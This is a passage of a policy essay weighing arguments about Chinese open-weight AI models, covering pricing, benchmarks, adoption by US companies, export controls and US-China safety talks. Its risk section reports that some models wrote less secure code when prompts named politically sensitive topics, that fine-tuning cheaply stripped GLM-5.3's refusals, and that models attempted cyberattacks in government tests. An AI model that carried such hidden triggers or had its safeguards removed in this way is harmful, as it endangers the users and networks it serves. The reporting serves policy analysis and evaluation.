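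DeepSeek's finances support his view. The company raised about 50 billion yuan (roughly $7.5 billion) in 2026 from investors including a national AI fund and private companies such as Tencent. Liang put in 20 billion yuan of his own to keep control, and ChinaTalk noted that he could have taken far more from state funds. However, Liang told investors that he bought Huawei chips mainly to support the Chinese hardware industry, so he shares at least one of Beijing's aims.

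The state has more obvious influence over which chips labs buy and whether their staff can travel. Some labs told Lambert that they buy Huawei chips because they are instructed to, but leave them unused. Since about May 2026, leading AI staff at private companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed official approval to travel abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). These controls are in tension with a policy of international openness, but they don't require labs to publish anything.

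### Soft power

Soft power is a country's ability to get what it wants through attraction, without threats or payments. Discussions of Chinese open models often combine three separate claims about it:

- Open releases win China goodwill abroad.
- The Chinese government uses the models in its diplomacy, especially with poorer countries.
- Labs release their models in order to help that diplomacy.

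The evidence for diplomatic use is strong. At the 2026 conference, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, whose 29 founding members include Indonesia, Brazil, Senegal and Pakistan. China has also planned about 5,000 training places through bodies such as the African Union. The British policy institute Chatham House argued in *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) that Beijing's bid to write the rules for AI would lack force without popular Chinese models.

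Downloads show that people find a model useful, but goodwill toward China is harder to demonstrate, since a developer can use Qwen every day without thinking better of the country. Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, met American AI investors who admired Xi's speech and wished their own president would offer such a vision. Schneider compared the speech to Xi's promise of openness at Davos in 2017. Within weeks of that promise, China was putting economic pressure on South Korea. His colleague Irene Zhang pointed out that Kimi K3 costs more than earlier Chinese models, which is a difficulty for the poorer countries Beijing hopes to attract. Free weights do not solve this, because someone still has to pay for the chips that run the model.

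There is little evidence that labs publish models for diplomatic reasons. Lambert thinks they most want to reach American businesses, which spend the most but rarely sign contracts with Chinese companies. When he visited Z.ai, he saw a live display of its API use. He recalled that about two-thirds came from China and 20 per cent from the United States, with the rest from Singapore, South Korea and Japan. Those figures cover the company's own service, not people who download the weights.

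Of the three claims, Shao clearly makes the one about diplomacy, since she wrote in 2025 that the government wanted to spread AI in the Global South. On goodwill, she claims only that open weights earn a lab visibility and developers' trust. She does not say that labs release models to serve Beijing, and her denial of a "grand strategy" implies that they don't. She and Graylin want both countries to treat civilian AI as a "global public good", but this is a proposal for governments, not an explanation of the labs' motives.

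### Limits on the most capable models

By mid-2026 Chinese officials had begun to consider whether some models were too valuable or dangerous to share. They talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting overseas access, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (The Straits Times, 8 July 2026). Xi praised open source about ten days after that report, and Moonshot published K3's weights before the end of July.

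Zakaria saw no system in the government for catching a dangerous model before its release. Irene Zhang thought the internet regulator was probably in close contact with the labs and knew more than it would learn from its formal tests.

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban exports of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data. Exports of models with at least 2 trillion weights, or with certain world-leading abilities, could face restrictions. Chan (2026) observed in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* that both Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max exceed 2 trillion weights.

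The draft still favours openness in some respects. Technology that is already public would be exempt, so the controls would not cover K3's existing weights, and new open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. The commerce ministry also excluded access through APIs, websites and apps from the controls, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Companies had to start registering certain overseas transfers immediately, while the ministries took comments on the draft until 15 November. An account linked to Chinese state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October. ChinaTechNews, which relayed the announcement in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), added that the draft offers automatic licences for open-source releases.

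If the licences really are automatic, the rules will change little for most labs. If officials use them to review the strongest models, labs will have a new reason to keep those models on their own servers, because they can sell access abroad through an API without an export licence. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which is above the 2-trillion threshold, as an API-only model the day after the comment period ended. But Alibaba usually releases Max models this way, so the timing may be a coincidence.

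## What worldwide use of Chinese open models would mean

Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed fits an argument Shao and Graylin had made in Fortune three months earlier, that "the true race is really between open and closed" models and that people pay too much attention to whether a model is American or Chinese. They think it matters more whom a model serves and how people use it. They expect more and more businesses to adopt open models if those models keep catching up at a fraction of the cost. They also see little sense in a "trillion-dollar zero-sum race" between the United States and China.

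### Open against closed

*China isn’t trying to beat the U.S. at AI* (Ngai and Leung, 2026) quotes Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese company 01.AI, as saying that many American students and researchers use Chinese models "not because they're Chinese but because they're open". American companies also disagree with one another about open models. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote a letter supporting them in summer 2026, and other executives quickly backed it. Anthropic had not signed by early August. Nvidia has its own interest in open models, since it can sell chips to anyone who runs them.

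Among the best models, however, nearly all the open ones are Chinese and nearly all the closed ones are American. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House committees on homeland security and China published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. The top American open-weight model came tenth in the ranking they used, behind six Chinese ones, according to *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), an account of the investigation on the blog Bot Mutiny. An American company that wants the best model it can download will therefore usually end up with a Chinese one.

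Many American supporters of open models also argue in national terms. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). A commentary in Fortune (2026) divides the race differently from Shao and Graylin, with America winning on capability but losing on distribution. This division explains better than theirs why governments still care who makes the open models.

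### The price comparison

Shao and Graylin's main example is DeepSeek V4 Flash. The version launched on 31 July 2026 cost 60 per cent less per task than GPT-5.6 Luna. It scored 50, one point below Luna, on the Intelligence Index, which the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis calculates from the results of several tests. Shao and Graylin therefore ask why a business would pay more for similar quality.

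They were right to compare the cost of a task rather than the price of a token, because models need different numbers of tokens for the same work. Input tokens cost $0.14 per million for V4 Flash and $5 for GPT-5.5, a larger OpenAI model, a 36-fold difference. But V4 Flash produced 210 million tokens on the index's tests, while the median for comparable models was 62 million, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (max)*.

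The 60 per cent saving applied to DeepSeek's own API. It came largely from a discount on cached tokens, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash正式版跑分亮相* (2026), a report on the ifeng news site. When a request repeats text that the host has recently processed, such as a long set of instructions, the host can reuse its earlier work and charge less. DeepSeek takes about 98 per cent off the price of cached tokens, compared with 90 per cent at most companies.

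Suppose a coding agent sends a million input tokens at $0.14 per million, and 900,000 of them are repeats. The input costs about 1.7 cents with DeepSeek's discount on repeated tokens, and about 2.7 cents, roughly 60 per cent more, with the usual discount.

A customer who wanted the full saving therefore had to send its data to DeepSeek. Shao and Graylin present low prices and data security as two advantages of open models, but customers who paid the price they quote did not get the security. Another weakness of the example is that Artificial Analysis listed this version of V4 Flash as proprietary at launch, so users could not yet download the weights and move them to a different host.

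### How the comparison stands after later releases

DeepSeek released its next version, V4.1 Flash, in October with open weights and higher prices. It costs $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)*. The output price is more than four times the July version's.

Ten days after that release, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a harder index, in which 60 per cent of the score depends on tests with private questions or answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points. V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 were the best models with published weights, at 32. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro reached 46, but Moonshot had not yet released its weights. Even counting K3.1 Pro as open, the gap to the leader was 12 points, compared with 3 on the previous version of the index.

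Much of that change came from the new tests, since V4.1 Flash had scored 45 on the older index. Developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen, so the drop may mean that open models had been tuned to public tests. But the new index also includes difficult scientific work, on which open models did especially badly. They did better at programming. V4.1 Flash scored 28 per cent on a private test of whether a project's maintainer would accept a model's code, while GPT-6 Luna, the successor to the model in Shao and Graylin's comparison, scored 25.2 per cent (杨, 2026, *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*).

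By mid-November, Chinese models had also lost their price advantage, at least on this index. Artificial Analysis draws a frontier of models that no other model beats on both score and cost per task. After OpenAI released GPT-6.2, the frontier contained only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). For any Chinese model, a customer could find an American one that scored at least as well for the same price or less. A company may still save money by training a small open model for one narrow job, a use the index does not measure.

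Shao and Graylin also wrote that open models may be "no more than a few months behind". Other estimates of the gap are somewhat longer. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for GLM-5.3 on cybersecurity alone.

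### How many people use the models

Xinhua and the House chairmen both cite Chinese models' 41 per cent share of Hugging Face downloads. Downloads are a poor guide to use, because an automated testing system may fetch the same small model hundreds of times, while a company with millions of customers may download a large one once. The figure also leaves out ChatGPT, Claude and every other closed service, since Hugging Face distributes only models that people can download.

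OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models through one API, ranks models by weekly tokens, which is closer to a measure of actual use. Chinese models held the top five places in July 2026. But OpenRouter's customers can easily compare prices and switch models, so they are probably more likely than most users to choose a cheap one. The ranking also omits self-hosted models and requests that customers send directly to a lab. Ngai and Leung put Chinese open models at a third of all language-model use worldwide, but neither measure is enough to confirm that figure.

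Shao has observed that American use began with start-ups short of money and spread to larger companies, some of which pair a Chinese model with a closed American one. Nolan (2026) likewise reported in Fortune in August that more large businesses were warming to Chinese open models. The coding platform Cursor uses such a pairing, offering closed American models alongside its own flagship, Composer 2. Cursor's maker, Anysphere, built Composer 2 on a Moonshot model, which the public learned only after an independent developer identified it.

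The House investigation found similar use at two companies better known to consumers. Airbnb runs customized Qwen models for customer support. One is part of an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the committees that it had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. It counted any family for which it had spent at least $5,000 on computing, so some of these uses may be small.

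Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, which shows how widely a lab's work can spread without bringing it any income. The chairmen found the use hard to trace because a company can take the weights, rename the model and put it into a product without signing a contract with anyone in China.

### The case against a US ban

Shao and Graylin oppose an American ban on open-weight models. They argue it would hurt the United States more than China, because American companies would pay a premium for something their foreign competitors could get cheaply. They also reject the usual security argument, because companies can keep their data in the United States by hosting the models themselves or using an American host. They conclude that the only reason for a ban "may be an anti-competitive one".

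They are right about where the data go, as long as the company restricts the model's access to the internet. Airbnb, for example, runs its Qwen models on a provider's servers in the United States.

Other risks remain wherever the model runs:

- **Hidden flaws.** The House chairmen cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. Ordinary testing could easily miss this, because few companies would think to include such topics in a programming test.
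- **Censorship.** In 2025 CAISI warned that censorship in DeepSeek's models might pose risks to developers and consumers, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. This matters more for a school or a news service than for an assistant that changes hotel bookings.
- **Weak safeguards.** CAISI and its British counterpart found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in their tests.
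- **Dependence.** A company can keep the weights it has, but it needs new releases to keep up with competitors. The lab may close its next model or tighten the licence.

Shao and Graylin's conclusion is too strong, because these reasons for caution have nothing to do with protecting OpenAI or Anthropic from competition. Openness helps address some of the concerns, though, because outside researchers can examine the weights and retrain the model.

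In their report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairmen compare Chinese open models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which spread through American networks because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later created a $5 billion program to remove it. In the foreword, the chairmen argue that AI models could be even harder to remove because companies adapt and rename them.

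DoorDash's evidence only partly supports that comparison. The company said it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that one embedded in a larger system might take up to six months. Such a replacement is expensive, but much easier than replacing radio equipment across a country. A downloaded model also keeps working without its maker, whereas network equipment usually needs the manufacturer's updates and spare parts.

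The chairmen's 12 recommendations would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). This is narrower than the complete ban that Shao and Graylin argue against. The chairmen also want a list of the AI models inside a product and a program to build American open models. Airbnb could keep using Qwen for customer support under these rules.

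The cost argument is stronger against a general ban than against these limits, but the November prices weaken it in both cases. A company that pays a host by the token could now switch to an American model at little or no extra cost. Companies that need to modify a model would lose more, because the United States lacks a competitive open-weight alternative, as the chairmen themselves found. A ban would also do little to prevent misuse, since a criminal in another country could still download the weights.

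### Misuse and the argument for cooperation

Shao and Graylin treat the danger of misuse as a reason for openness. They reason that if criminals and terrorists can misuse open models, both the United States and China are at risk, so the two governments should work together on safety guidelines and evaluations. They conclude that both countries should "collaborate and embrace open-source".

The danger is real enough to support the first part. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. The House chairmen, citing public reports, write that the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A hosted model could have powered the same tool, so the case is better evidence that people misuse cheap AI than that publishing the weights led to the attack.

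Government tests show that the risk is growing quickly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes an exercise in which models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models with their safeguards turned off. The network had no active defenders, so success there does not mean a model could break into a well-protected company.

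Two months later CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, found the model's safeguards easy to bypass but noted that its abilities could also help defenders.

Shao and Graylin leave out a step, because a shared interest in preventing misuse does not necessarily lead to support for open release. The two governments could just as well agree that labs should keep some models closed. A lab can block users of a hosted model or withdraw it, but developers lose control once they publish the weights, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

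Agreed guardrails would not solve the problem either if users can remove them. The House chairmen report that GLM-5.3 at first refused about 95 per cent of harmful requests, and that further work costing an estimated $4,400 cut the refusal rate to between 3 and 6 per cent. A joint rule requiring safeguards in every model would restrain people who use the lab's own service much more than people who download the model.

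Testing before release could do more, but only if a bad result can delay or prevent the release. The British and American testers published their findings about Kimi K3 on 23 July, during the 11 days between the launch of the hosted service and the release of the weights. That gap gave governments time to test the model, but they had no power to act on what they found.

An agreement could use that interval without ending open releases. Labs might publish most models freely and withhold only those above a certain level of danger, or delay those models while companies fix the weaknesses they can find. Anthropic took a similar approach with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected defenders about five months before GLM-5.3 made comparable abilities available to anyone who could download it. A delay of that length would help defenders even if it could not stop the abilities from eventually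 spreading.

### Openness as a check on power

The best argument against such limits is that they would leave the most capable AI in the hands of a few companies and governments, which could charge what they like, refuse service to a country or a competitor, or decide which questions their models answer. Published weights give everyone else an alternative. Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, has made a version of this argument. Shao and Graylin make a commercial one when they say open models threaten the frontier labs' ability to charge "a huge premium".

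The argument and the concern about misuse both depend on the fact that nobody can recall released weights. A government that could withdraw a dangerous open model could also withdraw one that its critics or trading partners relied on. Any rule that reduces the danger of misuse by controlling releases therefore gives more power to whoever applies it.

Open models check that power better when they are more capable and more people can run them. The models with published weights scored 26 points below the leader on the October index, so they offer the least protection for work that needs the most capable models, where power is most concentrated. The largest also need many expensive chips, so users who stop depending on a lab may depend on a cloud company instead. But they can choose among several cloud companies, and an older or smaller model is good enough for much everyday work.

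This makes a general ban on open weights hard to justify on safety grounds. It makes a narrow limit on the most dangerous models easier to defend, as long as developers and outside experts can see the test results and challenge the decision. Shao and Graylin support joint evaluation but do not say what should happen when a model fails.

### What US-China talks have produced

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement does not cover the release of civilian models.

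Shao and Graylin thought the summit between Donald Trump and Xi in May 2026 had created an opportunity to resume safety talks, and hoped that Xi's planned visit to Washington in September would advance them. Hall reported that month in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that the two leaders were due to discuss AI safety. By early December, the talks did not appear to have produced a joint rule on open weights or a shared system for testing models.

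Meanwhile, relations between the US and China over AI had become more hostile. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six leading Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and said the Chinese government probably knew. The US Commerce Department also places special export restrictions on Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 would be an obvious candidate for joint testing.

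The Chinese and American governments have begun to consider controls separately. China's draft export rules could limit which large models leave the country, while the House chairmen want to limit where Chinese models can be used in the United States. If both sets of proposals take effect, fewer Chinese open models may reach American companies, even without a safety agreement between the two governments.
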